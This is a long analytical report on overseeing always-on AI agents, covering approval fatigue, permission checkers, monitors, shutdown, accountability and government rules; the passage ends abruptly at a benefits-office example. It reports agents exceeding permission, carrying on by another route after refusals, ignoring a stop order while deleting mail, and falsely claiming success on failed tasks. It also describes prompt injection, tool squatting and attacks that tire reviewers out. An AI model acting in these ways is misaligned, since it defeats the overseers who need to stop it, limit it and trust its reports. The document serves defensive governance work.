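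Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible. However, Anthropic used its own model to classify them, and about half of the calls were for software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. An agent that mainly writes to customers would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

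### The argument that approval can't work

A sceptic can argue that approval will never secure an always-on agent:

1. The agent acts more often than people can check.
2. Reviewers who have to hurry approve by habit.
3. People could review only the dangerous actions, but then someone has to know beforehand which those are.
4. Nobody knows this for an agent that chooses its own steps, so dangerous actions get through either way.

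Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to check. Checking them all would take 16.7 hours, slightly more than two people can do in eight-hour shifts without a break. A single reviewer working one such shift would have about 14 seconds per request.

Whether a person can review every request depends on the number of agents and what they do. A school agent that asks for approval only before sending mail might make three requests a day, which a parent could read. A company with 40 agents that each make 50 requests a day would have 2,000 to review. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) likewise says that a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail, but not hundreds.

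### How people approve requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on the second premise. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

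The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an engineer at work. Anthropic also published the result while making its automated check the default, so it had a stake in the outcome of the comparison. But the drop after 50 prompts is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, which is more informative. Many of these rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people still read plans.

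Among the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. These answers may overstate how carefully people read. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a small study of 12 users, found that people can later describe having paid less attention but may not notice it at the time.

Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 31 of them the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, for example, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports, often because users wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

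People do better with a few readable prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied 18 actions, each described in a plain-language prompt, over a simulated day. They took about eight seconds per action and blocked 60% of those that went beyond the task. Of the 96 such actions they approved, 30 were a fairly harmless call to an airport to confirm a flight. But 12 of the 34 participants let the agent read private messages that it didn't need.

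Answering the 2,000 requests in eight seconds each would cut the total time to 4.4 hours. Nobody has shown that people would still block 60% after the first few hundred, and the coding experiment suggests they wouldn't. The second premise therefore holds for long streams of similar prompts, but not for every request a person has to answer.

### Knowing what is dangerous

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested something close to the third premise with automated checkers. They recorded how three coding agents handled tasks such as deleting old files. The products' own checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission. For 132 of these 143 actions, the rule the agent broke appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of the agent's tools. In one case, the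 user asked the agent to remove old experiment files but didn't say to remove only the user's own. A human reviewer who saw the same request would have had no better reason to refuse.

The researchers then added to each request a sentence stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. With this sentence, the checkers missed 8–26% of the 132 actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no forbidden action in 384 runs.

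Selecting actions for review takes knowledge, as the sceptic says, but people can sometimes supply it in a sentence. The result is a best case, because the researchers took their sentences from the answer key. A parent who writes "only email people connected with the school" has not said which of those people may see a medical note.

### Risk tiers, limits, delays and monitors

The usual reply to the objection about workload is to sort actions by risk and ask for approval of only the riskiest. If 0.8% of the 2,000 daily requests are for irreversible actions, a reviewer sees 16 a day, which take eight minutes at 30 seconds each, or 80 minutes at five minutes each. This keeps the workload manageable, provided someone sorts the actions correctly.

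Letting users choose which actions needed their approval worked badly in Yan's experiment. Another 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide those cases one by one, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. They blocked 40% of all overreach, less than the participants who were asked to approve every action. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected, but the experiment can't show why they blocked less.

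Attackers can also exploit the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks that tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. If the coding testers are typical, an attacker might wear a reviewer down by sending 50 dull requests before the dangerous one.

A spending limit works even if nobody recognises the danger. If the procurement agent can pay out at most €4,000 a day and an accountant checks the payments weekly, a hijacked agent can lose at most €28,000 before the check. The limit has to cover the day's total, since an agent can split a large payment into small ones. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think catastrophic accounts of agents are overstated, partly because people can impose credit ceilings, computing quotas and access limits. These do contain many losses,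 but a spending limit doesn't cap the harm from sending a medical note to the wrong recipient.

Delay gives people time to object. The parent could hold the agent's outgoing mail until eight in the morning and read the night's messages together, though an urgent reply would arrive late. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a faster version for coding agents, called Caper:

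1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace.
2. It runs the proposed command there and records which files it changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts.
3. A separate model compares these effects with the user's task.
4. The system keeps the result, or restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

This helps because a command's effect can depend on a file that the prompt doesn't show. A "clean" command, for example, may delete temporary files in one project and the whole source code in another. In tests where the harm was hidden in a routine-looking tool, 7.8% of tasks still ended badly with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six other systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was safe. The method can't undo anything that leaves the workspace, such as an email or a bank transfer, so Caper switches off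 outside network access while the command runs.

An automated monitor can check all 2,000 requests. If two a day are dangerous, reviewers who catch 13.6% let through about 1.7 a day, while a monitor that catches 89% lets one through every four or five days. Willison (2026) agrees that monitoring is better than constant confirmation but objects that 11% of dangerous requests still get through. He would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to harmful tools or data.

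The 89% also applies only to clearly dangerous commands. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 actions that broke unstated limits and blocked 19 of 52 legitimate ones. Clear limits don't prevent every error either. In one run with the added sentence, the checker in OpenAI's Codex gave 30 medium-risk actions a low rating for authorisation but still approved 16 of them, mostly because it judged the effects small or reversible. Reversibility is a good reason to skip a human check on permitted actions, but it doesn't authorise an agent to do things it has no permission to do, such as deleting a colleague's files.

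A hurried human reviewer adds little to a monitor. In Anthropic's experiment, the monitor missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The evidence supports reserving approval for a few irreversible actions, shown with their likely effects, after hard limits and automated checks have dealt with the rest.

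### Two official rules on when to ask

The six agencies say that system designers or operators, never the agent, must decide when an action needs human approval. They want approval for high-impact actions, such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. Requests to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a person has reviewed them.

There is good evidence against relying on agents to decide when to ask for help, because they can load a warning and still not act on it. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operated software through its screens. In every relevant run with a DeepSeek model, the agent loaded the page with the decisive fact before acting, yet 39% to 87% of runs ended with the agent confirming a harmful action.

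Agents' own questions can still be useful. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The agencies' rule lets an agent ask more often than its operator requires. The agencies also want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, which works only when the agent recognises that it is uncertain.

China's Implementation Opinions divide decisions into three classes: those only the user can make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent can make on its own. The text calls for clear boundaries between these classes but doesn't define them. In Geopolitechs' translation, the user keeps the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and has the final say over them.

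The two rules differ most when the user isn't the operator, as when a bank runs an agent for its customers. The agencies' rule lets the bank decide that transfers under €500, for example, need no approval. The Chinese text gives the customer a say as well. It also reserves some decisions for the user, which might include consent to a child's operation. The agencies' approval rule reserves none, though the agencies do forbid agents to change their own privileges.

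A final say over an action the agent has already taken does little to protect users unless they can reverse it. A customer can cancel a bank transfer that hasn't gone out yet, but may not be able to cancel one that has reached another bank. The Chinese classes would therefore protect users best if irreversible actions always needed authorisation. Even then, both rules depend on a person reading the request.

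A refusal also needs a clear meaning. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, Codex stopped asking and carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route was consistent with the refusals. Clicking "deny" doesn't show whether the user means "don't open my password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password."

### What a shutdown has to stop

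Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting mail from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A message to the model is only more input, so a reliable stop has to work through the surrounding software. Ending the model's current turn is not enough, because much of an always-on agent exists outside the model.

| What can continue | Why | How to stop it |
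|---|---|---|
| Running tasks | A program the agent started can run without it | End the program and check for half-finished work |
| Credentials | A copied token works without the agent | Revoke tokens and change shared passwords |
| Sub-agents | They may run on other machines | Stop each one and block any that aren't registered |
| Scheduled jobs | A timer can start the agent again | Disable timers, message triggers and start-up entries |
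| Stored memory | Old notes can lead the agent back to the task | Save a copy as evidence, then restore a clean version |

The safest order is usually to cut off outgoing access first, then disable the triggers, revoke the credentials and end the programs. If the parent starts by disabling the timer and leaves the token valid, a sub-agent can go on sending mail while she deals with the rest.

The six agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job ends. Such credentials limit the damage if someone overlooks a sub-agent. To restore a poisoned memory, the operator needs a copy from before the hostile email arrived, so the system has to keep old copies for months.

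Stopping an agent suddenly can do harm. If it is stopped halfway through moving a customer database, it leaves two incomplete copies. If it is stopped after ordering goods but before recording the order, a clerk may buy them again. Operators therefore need a list of unfinished work and, for some tasks, a safe point at which to stop. If an agent is leaking data, though, stopping it immediately may do less harm than letting it continue, even if that leaves a database broken.

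An operator can check a shutdown by monitoring the system until after the next scheduled job was due. No new program should start, and no service should receive a request that uses the old credentials.

### Cause, explanation and responsibility

In another of the six agencies' scenarios, several agents work together on a task such as approving payments, and the outcome is wrong. Suppose a company pays €8,000 into a supplier's old bank account. The planning agent asked for the supplier's details, the retrieval agent returned a contract from 2023, and the execution agent paid the account listed in it.

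To find the cause, an investigator looks for a change that would have prevented the payment. She might rerun the task without the 2023 contract. The agencies warn that the same prompt can lead to different actions, so one rerun proves little and she may need 20. She may also find several causes. The retrieval agent chose the wrong contract, but nobody had marked it as out of date, and the payment system didn't compare the account with the supplier list.

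To explain the payment, the company has to say why the retrieval agent chose the 2023 version of the contract. The agent may have written that this version was "the most complete", but its written reasoning isn't necessarily a full account of what produced the choice. The company can therefore know exactly which step failed and still not have a good explanation for the failure.

Whoever answers for the payment has to pay the supplier, try to recover the money and change the system. The company can decide who that is before anything goes wrong, and the agencies advise organisations to set out legal accountability and ownership of risks in their policies. A finance director who owns the risk can pay the supplier the same day, even if nobody ever finds the cause. Without a named owner, the teams behind the three agents can each point out that their agent followed its instructions.

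Logs are most useful for finding the cause. A good log records which agent called which tool, the input, the result, and who in the delegation chain authorised the call. In this case it would show that the 2023 contract arrived just before the payment. But the agencies note that tools may act outside the area an organisation monitors, and that long, repetitive logs can make the important line hard to find. In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 58% wanted lasting records or audit logs, while 42% said they sometimes cut short or skip reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

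An agent's own report of what it did is not enough alone. *CURA* (2026) ran an agent on 361 computer tasks. In 64 of its 71 failures, the agent claimed success at the end, and it never declared that it had failed. The agencies recommend comparing agents' reports with system logs and giving agents no write access to those logs. China's Opinions suggest exploring blockchain, a kind of shared record that is hard to alter, to make agents' behaviour traceable in key settings. Such a record could show that nobody had changed an entry later, but not that the entry was true or complete.

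A log of approvals can show that a clerk approved a request for €8,000 at 10:42, but not that she understood it. If she had 14 seconds and saw only a supplier number, the manager who set her workload and the designer who wrote the approval prompt had more power to prevent a mistaken approval than she did. But if approvers were always excused, they would have little reason to read carefully. A company could therefore hold them responsible when the request showed the problem and they had time to notice it. To apply that rule fairly, the company has to record what appeared on the approver's screen and how many other requests were waiting.

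## Rules and guidance proposed by governments

Governments can require companies to decide in advance who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. Several governments published documents on agents in 2026, but few of these impose any requirements yet.

### Guidance, standards, laws and bills

Guidance is a government's advice to organisations, which they don't have to follow. A technical standard specifies how to build or test something, so that products work together and buyers can check what they are getting. Most standards are also voluntary. A law creates duties that a regulator or court can enforce, while a bill creates none until the legislature passes it.

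China's Implementation Opinions and the US executive order of June 2026 are instructions from each government to its own departments. They affect companies mainly through what those departments do in response.

Voluntary documents can also have legal consequences later. If a benefits office writes guidance into its contract with a software supplier, the supplier has to follow it. A licensing authority can reject products that don't meet a standard, and a court deciding whether a company was careless may consider what official guidance recommended at the time.

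| Measure | Kind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Guidance from six agencies | Published in May 2026, voluntary |
| Singapore's framework and security addendum | Guidance | Version 1.5 from May 2026, addendum from June, both voluntary |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Work towards standards | Under way since February 2026 |
| China's Implementation Opinions | Instructions to regulators | Issued on 8 May 2026, with no start date or penalties |
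| China's agent interconnection standards | Technical standards | Released on 26 June 2026 |
| China's notice on devices with agents | Licensing rule | Published on 6 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Law | In force, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US executive order on AI models | Instructions to departments | Issued in June 2026, voluntary for companies |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals in Congress | None is law |

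### The six agencies' five groups of risk

In their May guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide the risks of agents into five groups. Privilege risks come from too much access, as with the procurement agent. Design and configuration risks come from careless set-up, such as checking the support agent's permissions only once. Behaviour risks include misread requests and the uptime agent's shortcut. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. Accountability risks arise because it is hard to find out what caused an action.

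The groups describe where a weakness lies, so one incident can belong to several. For example, the agencies warn of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name or a very similar one. They class this as a structural risk, but how much the malicious tool can steal depends on the agent's privileges, and poor logs may not show which tool the agent used. The groups are therefore more useful as a checklist for planners than as categories for counting incidents.

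The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, not as a separate discipline. This is practical because most large organisations already have people who control access and respond to incidents. The agencies also say that governance designed for people doesn't always carry over to agents, so they stop short of the view that agents only inherit old risks.

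### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies' main advice on where to use agents is to keep them to "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also advise against giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They don't define a low-risk task. The school agent's task of telling a parent about a form seems low-risk, but the agent can also read a medical note. A strict reading of the advice would therefore rule it out, at least until someone restricts it to a mailbox that holds only routine school notices.

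The advice to confine agents to low-risk tasks is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance. The agencies open by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They then recommend special credentials for high-impact actions and human approval for high-stakes ones, which an agent confined to low-risk tasks would seldom need. One explanation is that they are writing both for organisations that haven't yet adopted agents, which should start small, and for those already using them for important work, which need to know how to limit the damage. The guidance gives a grid operator that already relies on agents many safeguards, but no plan for moving an existing agent out of a high-risk job.

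The agencies also leave unclear how long the restriction should last. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks and deploying agents incrementally, which implies riskier tasks later. They would expand an agent's scope based on continuous evaluation, but they consider today's evaluation methods so limited that reliable validation of an agent's security is "nearly impossible". An organisation that followed both statements would never have good enough evidence to expand. In practice it would have to accept weaker evidence, such as six months of real work without a serious error, and limit the harm the agent could do if that evidence proved misleading.

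Until practices and standards mature, the agencies recommend that organisations assume agents may behave unexpectedly, and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. This advice is easier to follow in services that can tolerate some delay. Suppose an agent cuts the time to decide a benefit claim from three weeks to one day. If the office then holds each payment for another 24 hours so that an official can cancel it, the claimant still gets her money 19 days sooner. A telephone company whose agent answers customers in ten seconds would lose nearly all the benefit from the same delay.

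### More than a hundred recommendations

The agencies list over 100 practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, including 14 for monitoring and auditing, and add 18 prerequisites in an appendix. If each practice took two working days to put in place, 100 of them would take one person 200 days, or most of a working year. A bank could do that much work, but a small town council with two technicians probably couldn't.

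The practices also differ greatly in difficulty, though the agencies present them in the same kind of list. Denying an agent write access to its own logs may take an afternoon, whereas "interpretability tools", which are meant to reveal the reasoning behind a model's decisions, are still a research subject. The agencies call strict least privilege critical and describe governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight as essential, but they don't say which of the 14 monitoring practices a council should start with.

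The agencies tell each organisation to assess its own risks. That is reasonable for organisations with security staff, since a hospital and a games company face different dangers and a fixed order of priorities may suit neither. For organisations without such staff, governments have chosen priorities before. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which the NCSC backs, asks small organisations for five basic kinds of control, such as prompt updates and limits on user access. A similar short list for agents could begin with four controls that don't depend on the model behaving well: narrow permissions, credentials that expire, a spending limit and a tested way to stop the agent.

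### Agents that approve each other's work

Several recommendations involve using agents to check other agents. The agencies suggest that a second agent compare each new task with the organisation's policy before work begins, and that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. For high-stakes actions, a person would also have to approve. These checks add little if the agents share a model and miss the same things, as the example of three agents checking payments showed.

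The agencies ask for "independent" monitoring systems, but they don't ask for independence among the agents that validate each other's outputs. They also warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms, so an attacker who can fool one agent may be able to manipulate the agents' vote. Having agents check each other could still be worthwhile. Three agents will catch some random slips, such as a misread digit, even when they run on one model, but they are a poor defence against hostile text that all three read.

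An organisation can improve the check by giving the agents different information. In the procurement case, one agent could read the invoice while another sees only the purchase order and the approved supplier list. The second agent never reads the attacker's sentence about a new bank account and so can't act on it. An ordinary program could also do much of this comparison, and more predictably.

### Singapore's framework

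Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and updated it to version 1.5 in May. The authority advises organisations to do four things: assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent, make people meaningfully accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life, and help users take responsibility for how they use it.

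The first aim differs most from the six agencies' advice, because Singapore doesn't restrict agents to low-risk tasks. It asks an organisation to weigh factors such as how sensitive the data is, whether the agent can change data as well as read it, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The organisation then chooses suitable uses and limits the agent's tools and autonomy. Under this approach, a benefits office could decide to let an agent approve payments, provided officials review the doubtful ones. An office keen to use the agent could also rationalise that decision more easily than it could under a plain instruction to avoid sensitive tasks.

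To support accountability, Singapore wants organisations to define the points at which a person must approve an action. It recognises automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it has usually been right. The coding testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, which suggests that the number of approval points matters as much as their position.

The June 2026 security addendum to the guidance on securing AI systems from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency directs system owners to map an agent's workflow and look for the steps where risk enters. For the school agent, such a map would show where a stranger's email joins the parent's instructions, which a general list of controls is less likely to bring to attention.

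### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports standards that industry develops, encourages open-source protocols that let agents work together, and funds or carries out research on agent security and identity. NIST can publish methods and convene companies, but it doesn't regulate them.

The work on identity has so far produced the concept paper that Booth and colleagues released for comment that month, and then the August and October posts on principles for agents' credentials and permissions. NIST also published its incident practices with NSA and CISA in October. These documents give security staff better questions to ask and some usable advice, but a benefits office can't yet require a certificate showing that an agent meets a NIST standard for agents.

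Slow progress has some advantages, since a standard that locked in the agent designs of early 2026 might have suited OpenClaw 1 better than OpenClaw 2.0. But companies keep building agents in the meantime, each with its own way of recording who authorised an action. Connecting those records later may take more work than agreeing on a format at the start.

### China's Implementation Opinions

Much of China's policy promotes agents. Of the 38 numbered items in Geopolitechs' translation of the Implementation Opinions, 19 describe uses that the government wants to develop, including power dispatching, medical diagnosis and drafting legal documents. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) places these uses in a wider programme, under which adoption of agents, smart devices and similar applications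 should exceed 70% by 2027. The six agencies would, for now, keep agents away from many of the uses that the Implementation Opinions promote.

Item 11 sets out the tiers. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the internet regulator and the sector's regulator decide which uses to permit. They then apply measures such as filing (giving the authority information about a product for its records), testing and recalls. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies to assess themselves, report information, and follow the rules of platforms and industry bodies.

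A tier based on the sector is simple to apply when the sector is clear, as in a hospital, but it fits general assistants less well. A caseworker who uses OpenClaw to summarise claim files is doing office work, but the files are sensitive and the office is a public body. The March notices restricted OpenClaw in state offices and treated such use as a danger. The Opinions don't list the sensitive sectors, so regulators will have to decide whether the tier depends on where an agent is used or on the work it does.

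Recalling an agent is also harder than recalling a car. A company can switch off a faulty version for everyone if the agent runs on the company's own servers, but not if it is a copy of open-source software, such as OpenClaw, on somebody's laptop. Even after a successful recall, an agent's memory may still contain a malicious note that the corrected version could read. A recall order would need to cover stored memory and add-ons as well as the program, but the Opinions don't address this.

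### Whether the Opinions bind anyone

English accounts of China's document on AI agents describe it differently. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it implementation guidelines. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as high-level opinions that prepare for a policy framework. Geopolitechs writes in a commentary that sensitive sectors "will face" filing, testing and recalls, which could suggest that companies already have these duties.

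The text supports Trivium's description. It sets no start date for duties, no penalties and no filing deadlines. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, by contrast, end with their effective date. Many of the items set only a general aim, such as improving the security of agents or promoting their use in industry. Items with firmer wording, such as item 11, place the duty on regulators, who must follow existing laws, regulations and standards. The closing part makes the three issuing bodies responsible for coordinating the work and refining the supporting policies.

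The Opinions are easy to misread. In the passage on mandatory standards, the three bodies support formulating them for healthcare, transport, media and public security, but the passage doesn't create any. The Chinese text that Sinocism prints beside its English translation uses the verb 支持, "support". The Cyberspace Administration of China tells reporters that the Opinions make clear the "bottom lines and red lines" for agents. The Opinions require agents to be safe, reliable and trustworthy, but they don't list forbidden uses.

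On 9 May, companies in China therefore came under no new duty to file their agents. They would still be unwise to ignore the document, because it shows how regulators intend to use their existing powers. Binding law may follow, since the State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster progress on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The same briefing reports that about two weeks before the Opinions appeared, the authorities blocked a foreign purchase of the agent company Manus and ordered the parties to undo the deal.

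### Registration, identity codes and phones

The Opinions propose to "explore" platforms on which agents could register. A platform would manage agents' digital identities, let users and other agents find them, and list what each can do. It might also record an agent's developer, protocols and compliance certificates. If a stranger's agent contacted a shop, the shop could look up the agent before dealing with it.

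Some of the technical groundwork followed within seven weeks. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the market regulator released a national standard on connecting agents on 26 June. One of its seven parts covers identity codes. The standard is meant to create a single identity system for all agents and provide standard components that companies can plug in to reduce their costs.

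A shop can use an identity code to check which agent it is dealing with, but not whether the agent is following its owner's wishes, because an agent hijacked by a hostile email keeps the same code. The code is more useful afterwards, when an investigator wants to know whose agent placed an order. A central register would also give the authorities a good deal of information about who uses which agent, and an owner might welcome the protection but be less happy about being recorded.

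On 6 November, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, one of the three bodies behind the Opinions, published a more concrete notice. It covers phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices that come with an agent installed. According to National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), as part of network access testing, these devices must pass checks on how well the agent and device work together. The notice also calls for assessing fraud risk and testing the device's anti-fraud abilities. Manufacturers must keep devices consistent with the licensed version, report major changes to the ministry and have the changed devices tested. Each agent should have a unique identity code, with the June standards as a reference.

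This testing requirement is firmer than anything in the Opinions because it works through an existing licence. A manufacturer that fails the tests risks losing access to the Chinese market, even if the notice itself sets no penalties. However, the requirement covers only agents that come with the device, so it doesn't apply when someone installs OpenClaw on their own laptop.

The rule on major changes fits ordinary software better than an always-on agent. Zhou (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, reports that a phone maker will need a plan, an expert assessment and consultation before offering an agent upgrade online to phones already in use. The maker knows when it releases an upgrade, but an agent that can install skills may gain a new ability without any update from the maker. The ministry would receive millions of reports if every new skill counted as a major change, but if none did, a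 phone could come to differ greatly from the one that passed the test.

The ministry also wants app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps. A bank could then refuse agents even when its customer has authorised one. This would protect customers from some hijacked agents and give the bank a say in whether agents can use its app, which least privilege alone doesn't. It could also let a large shopping app block a rival's agent and cite security as the reason.

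Companies have also made promises. Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, released a pact on 4 November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). A research institute under the industry ministry led the work. The eight commitments include strengthening defences and protecting users' data, but also deploying agents faster in industry. This is the kind of pact planned in the Opinions for lower-risk uses. HKU's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026) contrasts China's top-down approach with Singapore's bottom-up one. That contrast is fair for the 19 chosen uses, but China leaves a lot to companies for lower-risk uses.

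### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, has no separate category for agents. It applies to AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. An always-on agent easily meets this definition, but a script that only follows rules people wrote does not. Robodebt's income averaging would therefore probably have fallen outside the Act, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to such a system.

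The EU AI Act's requirements depend mainly on a system's intended purpose. The Act lists certain uses as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits. The company that provides such a system has to manage its risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and make sure that the system is accurate and secure and that people can oversee it. The office that uses the system has to assign competent people to oversee it. Before first use, a public body also has to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it.

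General-purpose agents are hard to fit into a law based on intended purposes. The developer of a personal assistant doesn't intend it to decide benefit claims, but an office that configures it to do so changes its purpose and can take on the provider's duties. A public body that thought it was only installing a tool could become responsible for documentation and testing without the means to do either.

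The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas that only do narrow or preparatory work, unless they profile people. An agent that sorts scanned payslips by date would probably be exempt, but one that summarises a claim and flags the applicant as unreliable probably would not. Cases in between are harder to judge, because an agent that starts by sorting documents can gain new tools and behaviours without anyone deciding that its purpose has changed.

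Companies that make general-purpose models have separate duties. They have had to document their models since August 2025, and makers of the most capable ones must also assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties cover the model inside an agent, but the model's maker can't assess a mailbox or payment system that an office connects to it later.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as benefits, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, as the *National Law Review* reported that month. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

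Supporters of the delay could point out that the technical standards companies need for compliance weren't ready. Without them, each company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight meant. But offices can install agents before the duties take effect. An agent that decides 4,000 claims a day, 250 working days a year, would decide about a million claims between December 2026 and December 2027. The GDPR would cover those claimants, but the AI Act's requirements for logs and a rights assessment would not yet apply.

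### The US executive order

The executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework that lets the US government examine leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in *Lawfare* argued that the result is a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

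The framework examines models, but much of what makes an agent dangerous depends on how it is later set up. Evaluators could find out in those 30 days whether a model tends to follow hostile text, but not whether a particular office will give it a permanent key to the payment system and let it install skills. *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public can't tell whether the tests include long tasks with tools and memory.

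The sudden withdrawal of a model also matters more for always-on agents than for chat assistants. When a chat assistant's model disappears, its users notice and choose another. An agent may stop overnight, or its program may switch to a backup model that is more vulnerable to prompt injection. A benefits office that depends on one model should know in advance whether its agent will stop or switch, and who will handle claims in the meantime.

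### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, described three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. States could keep stronger laws of their own. As of 4 December, none was law.

Proposals in the US Congress vary in strictness. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, whereas Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

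The liability rule is the most directly relevant to agents. It would help an organisation in the position of Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI and no access to the agents' records. OpenAI both made the model and ran the test, so Hugging Face would have little doubt about whom to sue.

The SAFE AI Act is harder to apply when different parties make the model, write the agent program and choose the permissions. In the PocketOS accident, the model came from Anthropic, the agent program from Cursor and the token from one of PocketOS's own files. PocketOS was the customer, so it may not count as a third party, but the car rental businesses that lost access to their bookings might. In a prompt injection, the attacker intends the harmful action but the developer doesn't, so a court would need to know whose intention matters under the Act. Under the October incident practices, the action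 counts as instructed.

The case for making developers pay for harm rests partly on who can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose a model's agents carry out 50 million tasks a year, and one task in 100,000 does $10,000 of damage to an outsider. The agents would then cause 500 incidents and $5 million of damage a year. Extra training that cost $2 million and halved the number of incidents would save outsiders $2.5 million, but a developer that isn't liable has no direct financial reason to pay for it. Individual operators also have little reason to act, because an operator with 1,000 tasks a year causes only $100 of expected damage, which is less than the cost of an afternoon's work on permissions.

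The objection is that some operators cause far more than their share of the damage. An operator that gives its agent access to every customer account might raise the expected damage a hundredfold, to $10,000 a year, and could prevent most of it with that afternoon's work. If the developer always paid, this operator would have no reason to do that work. Developers of open-weight models can also object that they can't see or restrict what people do with downloaded copies. A rule that let the developer recover part of the money from a careless operator would meet the objection about permissions and still give the victim somebody to sue.

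### One agent that approves benefit payments

Suppose a benefits office buys an agent from a supplier that built it on another company's model. The agent reads each claim, approves those that seem in order, and starts payments of up to €1,000 a month. It passes every other claim to an official, so it never rejects a claim itself.

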